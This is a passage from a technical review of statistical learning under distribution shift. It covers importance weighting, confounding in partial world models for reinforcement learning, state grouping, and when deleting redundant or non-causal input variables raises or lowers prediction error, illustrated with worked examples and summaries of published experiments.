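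Jiao and colleagues give an example where shifts in relevant and irrelevant inputs have separate effects. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + a(x₁ − ½), and otherwise 0. In training, all inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. In deployment, the density of each input xⱼ is 1 + τⱼ(2xⱼ − 1), which makes high values more common if τⱼ is positive. The model is deliberately too simple, since it predicts the same probability whatever the inputs are.

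Take 32 inputs with a = 0.8 and every τⱼ = 0.5. The expected excess loss over the best constant prediction is approximately:

| Weights based on | Excess loss with n examples |
|---|---|
| No inputs (unweighted) | 0.009 + 0.5/n |
| The relevant input | 0.53/n |
| All 32 inputs | 6.3/n |

Each irrelevant input multiplies the leading error by 1 + τⱼ²/3, the inverse of the effective fraction that this input leaves. Together, the 31 irrelevant inputs multiply it by 12. Weighting on all inputs is therefore better than not weighting only when there are more than roughly 650 examples, while weighting on the relevant input helps with far fewer.

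The evidence that reweighting helps neural networks is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019), in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training but had little effect once it separated the classes. If a network can fit every training example, there is little need to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others, so their relative weights matter little.

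Jiao and colleagues trained networks to compress the inputs into a few features, estimated the density ratio of those features, and fitted a weighted classifier on them. On six datasets, the weighted classifier was 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points more accurate than an unweighted one using the same features. This comparison is close to the one missing from Maia Polo and Vicente's experiments, although it used learned features and weights raised to a power. Weights based on the original inputs gave lower accuracy on all six datasets, by 0.6 to 9.5 points.

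The advantage largely disappeared when the networks started from weights pretrained on a large image collection. In each of four tests, networks were trained on three sources of photographs and tested on a fourth. Unweighted training was more accurate in three of the four tests, by 10 to 17 points. The photographs may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption, so these tests don't isolate the effect of weighting. But they give little reason to expect weighting to improve a model that already has good features.

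### Reweighting transitions towards a new policy

Builders of environment models usually fit a fixed log by plain maximum likelihood, as *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Importance weighting would instead give more weight to transitions that the new policy is likely to encounter. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search*, do this because a simple model can't describe the whole environment accurately. They choose the model p̂ that maximizes

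Σ γᵗ · ρₜ · gₜ · log p̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ)

The sum covers all logged transitions. γ is again the discount factor, and gₜ is larger when small changes to the policy would strongly affect the actions taken so far. The importance weight ρₜ is the probability of those actions under the new policy π divided by their probability under the behavior policy π_b:

ρₜ = Π π(uₖ | sₖ) / π_b(uₖ | sₖ), for k = 0 to t

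Each step multiplies this weight by another factor, much as each input did in the Gaussian example. Suppose the behavior policy pushes door A hard half the time and the new policy does so 70% of the time. Each factor is 1.4 or 0.6, and the average squared factor is 1.16, so each step divides the effective sample size by about 1.16. With 10,000 trajectories, the effective sample size falls to about 510 after 20 steps and 6 after 50.

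An alternative is to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each combination of state and action. This ratio doesn't require multiplying over steps, but it has to account for every state variable. *Live in the Moment* (2022) instead weights past data by differences between the policies, because each policy supplies too few samples to estimate the ratio. *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* (2022) retrains its model with estimated ratios, but limits their average in each batch and clips the gradients to keep training stable.

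In a related experiment on value learning, *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) found that multiplying the loss by estimated ratios hurt performance, probably because the gradients varied more. The researchers instead drew training examples in proportion to their ratios, which has the same effect on average.

Removing state variables can make these ratios much less extreme. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (Pavse and Hanna, 2022) studies off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's reward from data collected by other policies. In one of its tasks, a four-legged robot moves through a U-shaped maze. The robot's state has 29 variables, including its limb angles, but the reward depends only on its two position coordinates. Two policies may move the robot along almost the same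 path but rarely put its limbs at the same angles.

Pavse and Hanna prove that merging states never increases the variance of the true ratios. In a small example, two equivalent states have ratios of about 0 and 100, and merging them gives a ratio of 1. They also kept only the maze robot's position and similarly reduced the states of three other simulated robots, which gave more accurate estimates from the same amount of data. Each method used its best settings, which can't be identified without knowing the true answer.

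States that are merged must give the same reward for each action. To guarantee unbiased estimates of the ratios, they must also lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities, and the new policy must act identically in them. The four robot tasks met only the reward condition, so the full guarantee doesn't cover their results, though they are encouraging.

Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract Reward Processes*, build an environment model from merged states. They group similar states into clusters and estimate the probability of moving from cluster z to cluster z′ with weighted counts:

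P̂(z, z′) = (total weight of moves from z to z′) / (total weight of visits to z)

The weights are the products ρₜ, and a similar average gives the reward in each cluster. With the full weights, the model's predicted return converges to the true return for any choice of clusters, even one that discards information about the state. This holds because the model only has to predict one policy's average return. The model takes no action as input, so a planner can't use it to compare actions.

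Merging states does not by itself shrink the products ρₜ, so Chaudhari and colleagues reduce the products' variance by keeping only the last few factors. In the door example, keeping five factors leaves about 4,800 effective examples out of 10,000, however long the trajectory. Dropping the earlier factors introduces no lasting error if the last five clusters contain everything in the history that helps predict the next one. Otherwise, it adds some bias in exchange for lower variance.

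They tested the method on a pole-balancing task, a small video game and a simulator of sepsis treatment based on hospital records. The best sepsis model grouped 747 states into 16 clusters and had about a tenth of the error of the best existing method. Across 12 combinations of task and dataset size, the best setting always beat the existing methods, but the median setting did so in only seven. The researchers identified the best settings by comparing predictions with the true returns, and they have no reliable way to choose the clusters or the number of factors from the log alone. The method also requires the behavior policy's probability of choosing each logged action, which may not be known.

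## When the dropped variable had influenced the data-collecting policy

Dropping inputs makes density ratios less extreme, but the remaining inputs must be enough to predict the target. If they are not, the model's predictions depend on how its builders collected the data.

Write a for the kept inputs, including the action, and b for the dropped ones. Under covariate shift on the full inputs, p(y | a, b) is the same in training and deployment. A model that receives only a learns an average over b:

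P(y | a) = Σ_b P(b | a) · p(y | a, b)

The correct answer in deployment is the same kind of average with different weights:

Q(y | a) = Σ_b Q(b | a) · p(y | a, b)

If b is irrelevant, p(y | a, b) is the same for every b. The weights add up to 1, so both sums equal p(y | a), and removing b is safe however its distribution shifts. The sums also agree if b matters but has the same distribution given a in training and deployment. Otherwise they generally differ, so covariate shift on the full inputs becomes concept shift on the kept inputs.

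The gap between the two average outcomes at a given a is at most

(largest − smallest average outcome as b varies) × TV(P(b | a), Q(b | a))

where TV is again the total variation distance. In the earlier hinge example, a standard push opens door A by 30 degrees before oiling and by 45 after it. Suppose the hinge was stiff in 90% of the logged pushes but is stiff in only 10% of the deployment ones. A model without a hinge sensor learns an average of 31.5 degrees, while the correct average in deployment is 43.5. The gap of 12 degrees equals the bound, 15 × 0.8. More data from the same log would only estimate the 31.5 more precisely.

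Density ratios can fix this if they are based on all the inputs, but not if they are based only on the kept inputs, which have not shifted. For example, weighting each push on an oiled hinge by 9 and each push on a stiff one by 1/9 makes the smaller model converge to 43.5. But this requires hinge readings in the log, the hinge's distribution in deployment, and new weights whenever that distribution changes.

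In this example somebody had to oil the hinges. A new policy can have the same effect without any change to the environment. Split a into the kept part of the state, s, and the action, u. By Bayes' rule,

P(b | s, u) = P(b | s) · π_b(u | s, b) / π_b(u | s)

The ratio of the two policy terms is 1 if the behavior policy π_b ignored b, and the action then carries no information about b. If π_b used b, each logged action carries some information about b, which is no longer valid once another policy chooses the actions.

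### The bear in the forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that can stay home, for a reward of 0.6, or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent plans with a partial model, which predicts the reward from a sequence of actions but leaves out the type of bear.

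Suppose the behavior policy could see the bear, and hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. Nine out of ten hugs in the log then involve a teddy, so with unlimited data the model predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for a hug. The planner therefore goes to the forest to hug whatever is there, which earns only 0.25 on average. Staying home would have been better, since even an agent that looks at the bear before deciding can earn at most 0.5 on average in the forest.

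| Share of teddies and grizzlies hugged in the log | Predicted reward for visiting and hugging |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.85 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% | −0.35 |

The better the behavior policy was, the more the model overestimates the forest.

The figure of 0.85 accurately describes the hugs in the log, but it is not the effect of deciding to hug. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain this distinction with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. Looking only at days when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also selects for certain seasons, and so for a certain amount of rain, whereas switching it on for ten minutes regardless of the season does not. A planner needs the probability for the second case, usually written p(y | do(u)). In the forest, this probability weights the two bears by how often the agent meets them,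 not by how often they appear among the hugs.

The bear's type is a confounder, a variable missing from the model that influenced both the action and the outcome. Rezende and colleagues argue that any information about the environment that the policy uses and the model lacks is a confounder. But leaving it out only does harm if it also helps predict the outcome. If the behavior policy had chosen whether to hug based on the clock, the model could omit the clock and still predict 0.25. They also mention a medical case, in which a model could learn that leaving the hospital makes people more likely to be healthy.

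Confounding is a different problem from missing coverage. The log in the forest example is confounded even though it contains every combination of bear and action. The true-state predictors that Nam and colleagues tested had the variables they needed, but their training data lacked coverage.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that either problem alone can leave the effects of actions undetermined. The proof for confounding amounts to the following example. A demonstrator sees a coin flip that the log does not record, and presses a button whenever the coin shows heads. A lamp lights up after every press and at no other time. Either the button or the coin could control the lamp, and both explanations produce exactly the same log, so a larger model would not help. Pressing the button without looking at the coin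 would tell them apart, because the lamp would light every time if the button controls it and half the time if the coin does.

### Recording what the policy intended

One way to avoid confounding is to collect data with a policy that ignores the state, but such a policy may need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead use a variable z that lies between the policy's state and its action. The policy looks at the bear and chooses z, then chooses the action using only z. Once z is known, the action gives no further information about the bear. Such a z is a backdoor variable, and the effect of an action is

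p(y | do(u)) = Σ_z p(z) · p(y | z, u)

The intended action, hug or run, can serve as z if the agent picks its actual action at random with a small probability ε. With the 90% and 10% policy, the agent intends to hug on half of its visits, and the average reward for a hug on those visits is 0.85. On the other half, nine out of ten bears are grizzlies, so the average reward for an accidental hug is −0.35. The mean of 0.85 and −0.35 is 0.25, which is correct, even though the model never receives the bear's type.

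The planner can also consider policies that depend on z. Hugging only when the behavior policy intended to hug earns 0.425, so staying home is still better.

This method relies on the agent accidentally departing from its intended action. Rezende and colleagues set ε to 1% in their tree search experiments, so an agent with two actions would depart from its intention 0.5% of the time. Out of 10,000 forest visits, only about 25 would be hugs by an agent that had intended to run, and the estimate of −0.35 depends entirely on those visits.

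Other choices of z include the policy's action probabilities and the agent's whole internal state. A more informative z lets the planner evaluate more policies, but the model must predict z during rollouts, which is harder if z is large. To evaluate a policy that depends on anything other than the starting state, earlier actions and z, the builders must collect new data and retrain. They also need access to z, which is easy to get from a robot's own controller, but logs of human driving or medical treatment rarely record what people intended before they acted.

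A model that predicts complete observations doesn't need z, because its predictions include all of the policy's inputs. Such models are slow when the observations are images, so many developers prefer models that predict only part of each observation.

### Experiments with causally correct partial models

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random behavior policies for the forest task and calculated exactly what a model would learn from each. The best value found with the corrected model was never below the value of the behavior policy, and an agent could always achieve it in the real environment. The uncorrected model overestimated values when trained on data from good behavior policies and underestimated them when trained on data from bad ones. With z, even a bad policy is informative. For example, if a policy hugs 10% of teddies and 90% of grizzlies, an agent can earn 0.425 by doing the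 opposite of what the policy intends.

In another test, new policies were trained entirely inside learned models. The behavior policy visited the forest half the time, and once there it chose the better action with probability 0.9. Across 50 runs, the uncorrected model predicted returns above 0.6 for policies that earned less than that. Policies trained in the corrected model earned the optimal return of 0.6, matching its predictions.

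The problem also appeared in less artificial environments. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, planning with the uncorrected model scored visibly lower, although all the models were trained on data from the same policy. In a 3D maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right. The trained agent could see the food and usually walked towards it, so the direction it turned revealed where the food was. Rollouts from the corrected model ended with food about 50% of the time, as they should, while the uncorrected model produced food too often.

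MuZero, a planning system that uses an uncorrected partial model, did surprisingly well in these tests, partly because its value estimate for the first action alone is correct. In the forest task, the bias appears only when the search includes a second action, after the bear has arrived. In a deterministic environment there would be no bias, because the starting state and the actions would determine which bear appears.

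Using z protects only against changes in the policy. If grizzlies became more common in the forest, the corrected model's predictions would also be wrong.

### Grouping states

Merging states into groups also drops information, namely which state in the group the agent was in. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that counts how often action u leads from group g to group g′. With enough data, the counts approach

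p̂(g′ | g, u) = Σ_{s in g} ω(s, u) · p(g′ | s, u)

where ω(s, u) is the share of the logged uses of u in group g that took place in state s. If the two bears form one group, ω(teddy, hug) is 0.9 under the earlier behavior policy. A different behavior policy produces different weights, and so a different model of the same forest.

The weights cancel under the reward and transition conditions given earlier for merging states. Starre and colleagues also consider groups that meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose that, within every group, neither the rewards nor the probabilities of reaching any given group differ by more than η. With K groups and discount factor γ, a policy that is optimal in the grouped model then loses at most

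(2η + 2γ(K − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the real environment, whichever weights went into the model. This is a weak guarantee unless η is tiny. With ten groups, γ = 0.9 and η = 0.001, the possible loss is 1.82, where the maximum return is 10. For the two bears, whose rewards for a hug differ by 1.5, the bound says nothing useful.

Grouping states can also make the past relevant to prediction. In another example from Starre and colleagues, states 1 and 2 form group A, while states B and C remain separate. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4; otherwise, they lead to C. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. Over a long log, A is followed by B half the time, so the model predicts B with probability 0.5. But the correct probability is 0.6 if the agent has just come from B, and 0.4 if it has come from C.

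This dependence on the past breaks the usual proofs that counting gives an accurate model, because those proofs assume independent samples. Starre and colleagues instead prove only that the counts approach the weighted average above. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a fully faithful model would need to track how likely each underlying state is, given the entire history, and offers a training objective for finding groupings that don't require this tracking. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that one grouping is compatible with many different models, depending on the weights.

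### When the hidden variable's distribution shifts too

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar difficulty in imitating an expert rather than in learning an environment model. Each episode has a context, such as a patient's size and disability, which the expert saw but the log omits. The learner can see the context in deployment, where some contexts may be more or less common than they were for the expert.

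Suppose there are two contexts, and the expert went left in 70% of episodes and right in 30%. If the first context made up 70% of the episodes, the expert may have gone left in the first context and right in the second. If it made up 30%, the expert may have done the reverse. A learner that doesn't know how common each context was can't tell which policy the expert followed, and if it guesses wrong, it will take the wrong action every time.

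Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such cases exist whenever the context does not affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two expert policies can then produce the same log even though one is the best possible policy and the other is the worst. If the context affects how states change but not the reward, imitation is much safer, because any deterministic policy that visits states and takes actions as often as the expert did is optimal, provided every context in deployment also occurred in the expert's data.

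One experiment tested imitation in a simulated recommender system with 100 expert trajectories and 20 hidden user features. With no shift in those features, the learner reached an optimal score. Its performance fell as the shift grew, and when the features' distribution was the mirror image of the expert's, it learned a catastrophic policy even though its training objective still indicated success.

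The expert data becomes useful again when rewards are available. The researchers' method tries many random weightings of the expert's trajectories and keeps the one that best matches the states and actions of the current policy. It reweights whole trajectories because the context stays constant within each one. In four simulated care tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and drinking), expert data helped even without reweighting, and reweighting often improved the results further.

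When nobody recorded the confounder or a suitable z, it may still be possible to bound the answer from the log. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate an upper bound on the value of each state by assuming the best possible outcome wherever the behavior policy chose a different action. In the forest example, the policy hugged on half of its visits, so always hugging is worth at most 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925. Assuming the worst outcome instead gives a lower bound of 0.175. The reward for staying home, 0.6, lies between these bounds, so we cannot tell from this log whether visiting and hugging is better.

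Juliani and colleagues use their upper bound to guide exploration by agents that then learn in the real environment. In one test, a simulated hopping robot that could not observe the angle of its thigh joint, one of 11 state variables, reached less than half of its usual performance. Part of this loss comes from the missing information. Standard ways of using data from an agent with all 11 variables did not solve the problem. Guidance from the upper bound consistently worked better than those methods across their tests.

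Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine logs from several environments, none of which would be enough alone. They use instruments, which influenced the action but affect the outcome only through it, and proxies, which are imperfect measurements of the confounder. Their formal condition for carrying an effect from one environment to another is that, given the kept variables and with the action set from outside, the outcome does not depend on anything that differs between the two. These methods need strong assumptions about what caused what, which often can't be confirmed from the log itself.

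### A check before deleting a variable

Comparing the errors of models fitted with and without the variable on held-out transitions can be a badly misleading test when the behavior policy relied on that variable. If the policy had hugged every teddy and no grizzlies, the action would identify the type of bear, and a model without the bear's type would make no errors on the log. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding. Agents can learn to ignore variables that are redundant only under their own policy, then fail when something makes them leave their usual path. In *Breaking Habits* (2025), agents trained on the predicted return of each action failed in this way, while agents trained on how much better each action is than the policy's average were more robust.

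It is therefore better to ask about the environment and the behavior policy as well:

1. **What does the model have to predict?** In a rollout, the variable must be irrelevant to every predicted input as well as to the reward.
2. **Could the variable change any of these predictions once the kept inputs and the action are fixed?** Knowledge of how the environment works is the best guide. A test on the log is informative only if the variable took different values for the same kept inputs and action. If the answer is no, deleting the variable is safe. But a variable with no physical effect may still carry information about an unrecorded cause. The intended action does nothing to the bear, yet deleting it brings back the prediction of 0.85.
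3. **If it could, did the behavior policy use the variable, or anything related to it that the model lacks?** If so, keep the variable or find a suitable z. The formal requirement in Yu's paper is that, given the kept inputs, the action taken reveals nothing about what each possible action would have led to.
4. **If the policy did not use it, will its distribution given the kept state remain the same in deployment?** If so, deleting it loses some accuracy but leaves the average prediction correct. A new policy can change this distribution indirectly, for example if repeated hard pushes loosen the hinge.
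5. **Is it possible to try some actions without regard to the variable?** A small experiment can reveal a large bias. After 20 hugs of whichever bear appeared, the average reward would typically be within about 0.17 of 0.25, far from the predicted 0.85.

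## Cases where removing redundant or non-causal variables raised the error

Deleting a variable that adds no information beyond the other inputs does not change the best possible predictor, but it can make the fitted model worse if the log is too small to determine the model's coefficients. Many models then fit the log perfectly, and the deletion can change which one the fitting method returns. Other variables help predict the target without affecting it, as a symptom helps predict an illness. Deleting one of these loses information, so it reduces the error in deployment only if the variable's relation to the target changes enough there.

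### A redundant gauge and a single push

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear models with more coefficients than training examples. Infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the log exactly. Gradient descent started with all coefficients at zero reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm fit. Each step adds multiples of the logged inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients remain a weighted sum of those inputs.

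Their smallest example can be applied to a robot whose two arms push a door with forces z₁ and z₂, turning it by y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. A gauge on the door reads s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is its sensitivity to the second arm. The gauge is redundant because the two forces determine its reading. The log contains one push, by the first arm alone, with z = [1, 0], s = 1 and y = 2.

Without the gauge, the smallest coefficients that fit this push are 2 for the first arm and 0 for the second. With the gauge, the coefficients of the first arm and the gauge must add up to 2, and their sum of squares is smallest when both are 1. The model then predicts

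z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

It has never seen the second arm push, but it now predicts an effect of α for that arm. The true effect is 2. For a push of strength 1 by the second arm, the results are:

| α | Prediction with gauge | Squared error with gauge | Squared error without gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

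Removing the gauge raises the error exactly when α lies between 0 and 4. The log contains no evidence for either model's prediction about the second arm. One logged push by that arm would provide enough evidence, and the two models would then make the same predictions for as long as the gauge kept working.

The range also depends on the gauge's units, because the minimum-norm rule penalizes a coefficient of 1 equally for every input. In units that made the readings ten times as large, the model would rely almost entirely on the gauge, and removing it would raise the error only for α between 0 and about 2.02.

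### The general condition

For any number of inputs z, let the target be y = θᵀz and the redundant input s = βᵀz, without noise. The matrix Π projects onto the directions that the logged inputs span. The minimum-norm fit gives s the coefficient

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

The parts of θ and β that the log never reveals are θ⊥ = (I − Π)θ and β⊥ = (I − Π)β. In those directions, the model without s predicts no effect and the model with s predicts wβ⊥. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the deployment inputs. The coefficient on s that would minimize the deployment error is then

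w₀ = β⊥ᵀΣθ⊥ / β⊥ᵀΣβ⊥

Removing s raises the deployment error exactly when the fitted coefficient w lies strictly between 0 and 2w₀, where w₀ is the best coefficient. This means that s must be related to the target in the same direction in the unseen part of the data as in the log, and that w must be less than twice w₀ in size. This is equivalent to the two conditions that Khani and Liang prove. In the example with two arms, w is 1 and w₀ is 2/α, so removing s raises the error when α is strictly between 0 and 4.

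Because the condition contains Σ, the same deletion can help in one deployment and hurt in another. Suppose the robot has a third arm, all three true coefficients are 2, and the gauge reads z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After one push by the first arm, the model with the gauge predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. It is exactly right about the second arm, where the model without the gauge has a squared error of 4. On the third arm its squared error is 16, again compared with 4. If the forces of these two arms are independent with mean zero, removing the gauge raises the error only when the second arm's force has more than three times the variance of the third's. (The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two arms, but its general condition gives this result.)

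With four or more inputs and few enough examples, knowing θ and β is not enough to tell whether removing s helps, unless s is proportional to the target y, in which case keeping s never raises the error. Balancing the data so that s and y are statistically independent doesn't guarantee that removing s helps. But removing s can help even if s and y take the same pairs of values in training and testing. In one such example, the mean squared error is 0.94 with s and 0.5 without it.

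Removing one redundant input can also make the model rely more on another. In an example with two gauges, the first has a coefficient of 2/3 when both are present and 1 when the second is removed. An error in the first gauge then causes a larger error in the prediction.

These results are consistent with the earlier rule that dropping an input with a true coefficient of zero reduces the average error of least squares. That rule applies when there is enough data to determine every coefficient, and the harm in that case came from noise. These examples have no noise, and the harm or benefit comes from guesses about inputs that the log never covered.

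### Faces, comments and digits

Khani and Liang also tested neural networks and logistic regression on real data, giving each model an extra input or withholding it:

- With 1,000 labeled photographs of celebrities from the CelebA collection, a network predicted whether a person wore lipstick. The extra input stated whether the person wore earrings.
- With 500 labeled comments, a model predicted whether a comment was toxic. The extra inputs were 17 words for identities, such as "gay" or "black", which the researchers replaced with a neutral token in the other version.
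- With 1,000 labeled pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, a network predicted the left digit. The extra input was the label of the right digit, which matched the left one in 90% of pairs.

Every model still had access to the photographs and both digit images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 runs. The last column is for a self-training method explained below.

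| Test examples | Share of test data | With extra input | Without it | Self-trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: all | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Digits: all | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Matching pairs | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
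| Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| Comments: all | 100 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Removal lowered the average accuracy in all three tests, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The effects within groups were much larger and went in both directions. The training and test data had the same mix of groups, so these averages are weak evidence of how removal would affect accuracy under a shift. With a different mix, removal can raise the average. If the four groups of faces were equally common and the accuracy within each group stayed the same, removing the earrings input would raise the average from 73.3% to 77.6%. For the digits, removal would help once more than about 14% of the pairs differed.

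The models that used the extra input also relied heavily on that input being correct. Setting it to the most harmful value for each example lowered accuracy to 66.7% for faces, 47.3% for digits and 74.9% for comments.

The digit experiment matches the theory most closely, because the extra input identifies the digit in the right-hand image. The gap between the two models shrank as the number of labeled examples grew, which is expected if the extra input mainly affects predictions on unfamiliar images. The comment experiment is a weaker test, because removing the identity words also removed real information. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic only in combination with a particular identity. Some labels were also biased, and the identity words helped the model reproduce that bias.

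### Removing the input after training with it

The self-training method keeps the extra input's influence on the guesses but not the dependence on its value. It needs additional examples for which the inputs are known, including the redundant one, but the target is not:

1. Train a model on the labeled examples with the redundant input.
2. Use it to predict the target for the unlabeled examples.
3. Train a new model without the redundant input on both the real labels and these predictions.

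In the two-arm example, suppose an unlabeled push has z = [0, 1], so the gauge reads α. The first model predicts α, and the new model learns the coefficients 2 and α without using the gauge. Khani and Liang prove that in their linear setting, with more independent unlabeled examples than inputs, the new model makes the same predictions as the first. If the gauge later breaks, the new model's predictions don't change.

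This also means the new model inherits bad guesses. With α = 5, it would predict 5 for the second arm, and deleting the gauge would have been better. Self-training did better in the experiments than in the theory. It recovered most or all of the lost average accuracy on faces and digits and about half on comments, and it kept most of the improvement for people wearing only earrings.

### Causal inputs against all inputs on 16 tasks

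In theory, a model that predicts the target only from its causes keeps working however much the other inputs change, provided it has all the causes and the way they produce the target stays the same. A model that also uses a symptom to predict a disease can fail if a new drug suppresses the symptom. But the theoretical guarantee concerns the worst possible change, and under a mild one the symptom may still improve predictions.

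Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset comes in several domains. For diabetes, for example, these are racial groups. The researchers trained models in some domains and tested them both there and in domains that the models had not seen. They sorted the inputs using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner:

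- A causal input almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- The arguably causal inputs include all the causal ones. They also include inputs whose influence runs both ways and inputs that plausibly affect the target.
- An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.

The diabetes task has 25 inputs. Four count as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17 inputs, including obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Six inputs are anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

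Nastl and Hardt compared decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods meant for new domains, tuning each one separately for each set of inputs. In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the best accuracy both within and across domains, up to statistical error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in every task. Using only the causal inputs did not make accuracy more stable across domains, except in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model's accuracy fell less because it predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains with all inputs than with only the causal ones.

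Much of this reflects lost information rather than the merits of causal inputs. In two of the hospital tasks, the causal set contained five of 7,491 inputs, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of removing doubtful inputs. In 15 tasks, its drop in accuracy between domains was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full set, so removing the remaining inputs usually had no clear effect on the models' stability.

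Adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal or arguably causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. This was less expected, because on their own the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new domains.

Some of the classifications were probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the tests after removing each causal input in turn and after adding each excluded input to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for every task. Only one task, ASSISTments, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. This task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, and every subset that did better lacked the input naming the skill the question tested. That input is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt do not explain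 the result.

Algorithms that search for causes in the data did not help. PC, a widely used method, found causes in only four of 14 tasks. One of the supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks worked in the previous year, which is more plausibly a consequence.

As an explanation, Nastl and Hardt suggest that the domains may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions. The best predictor in one domain would then also be the best in the others, and a model that approximates it well would need no special selection of inputs. This is the earlier argument about covariate shift, applied to models with enough data to come close to the best predictor.

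### A reply about stable and unstable inputs

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the tests did not meet the conditions under which causal inputs should help. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks in which causal models had done worst by comparison. Using plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix, they found that many inputs labeled causal were among those whose relation to the target differed most between domains. These included place of birth and race for income, and age and some disabilities for health coverage. Many of the non-causal inputs had a nearly constant relation to the target across domains.

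If the causes were complete and correctly identified, their relation to the target should not have changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels were wrong or unrecorded causes had shifted. Their conclusion supports Nastl and Hardt's practical advice for these datasets, but weakens any inference about models that have all the causes. It also relies on comparing outcomes across domains, which a developer may not be able to do before deployment.

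They illustrate their point with simulated data:

y = ax + c·bᵀr + noise

Here x stands for the causal input and r for several non-causal ones. The factor c is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in testing. A linear model using all the inputs predicted better than one using only x when c was 1 in testing, but worse when c was −1.

Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, and let V be the variance of bᵀr. With unlimited training data, the model that uses only x has an excess error of c²V over a model that uses the test value of c. The model with all the inputs has an excess error of (1 − c)²V. At c = −1, these are V and 4V. The two errors are equal at c = 1/2, so deleting r helps only if the relation loses more than half of its strength.

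In the equation, r determines y just as x does. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a relation is unstable, whether or not it is causal.

### Hidden causes that differ between domains

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) offers an explanation for why non-causal inputs can help. If a hidden variable influences both the recorded inputs and the target, and its distribution differs between domains, the relation between the causal inputs and the target also changes. An input that has no effect on the target can reduce this problem if it carries information about the hidden variable.

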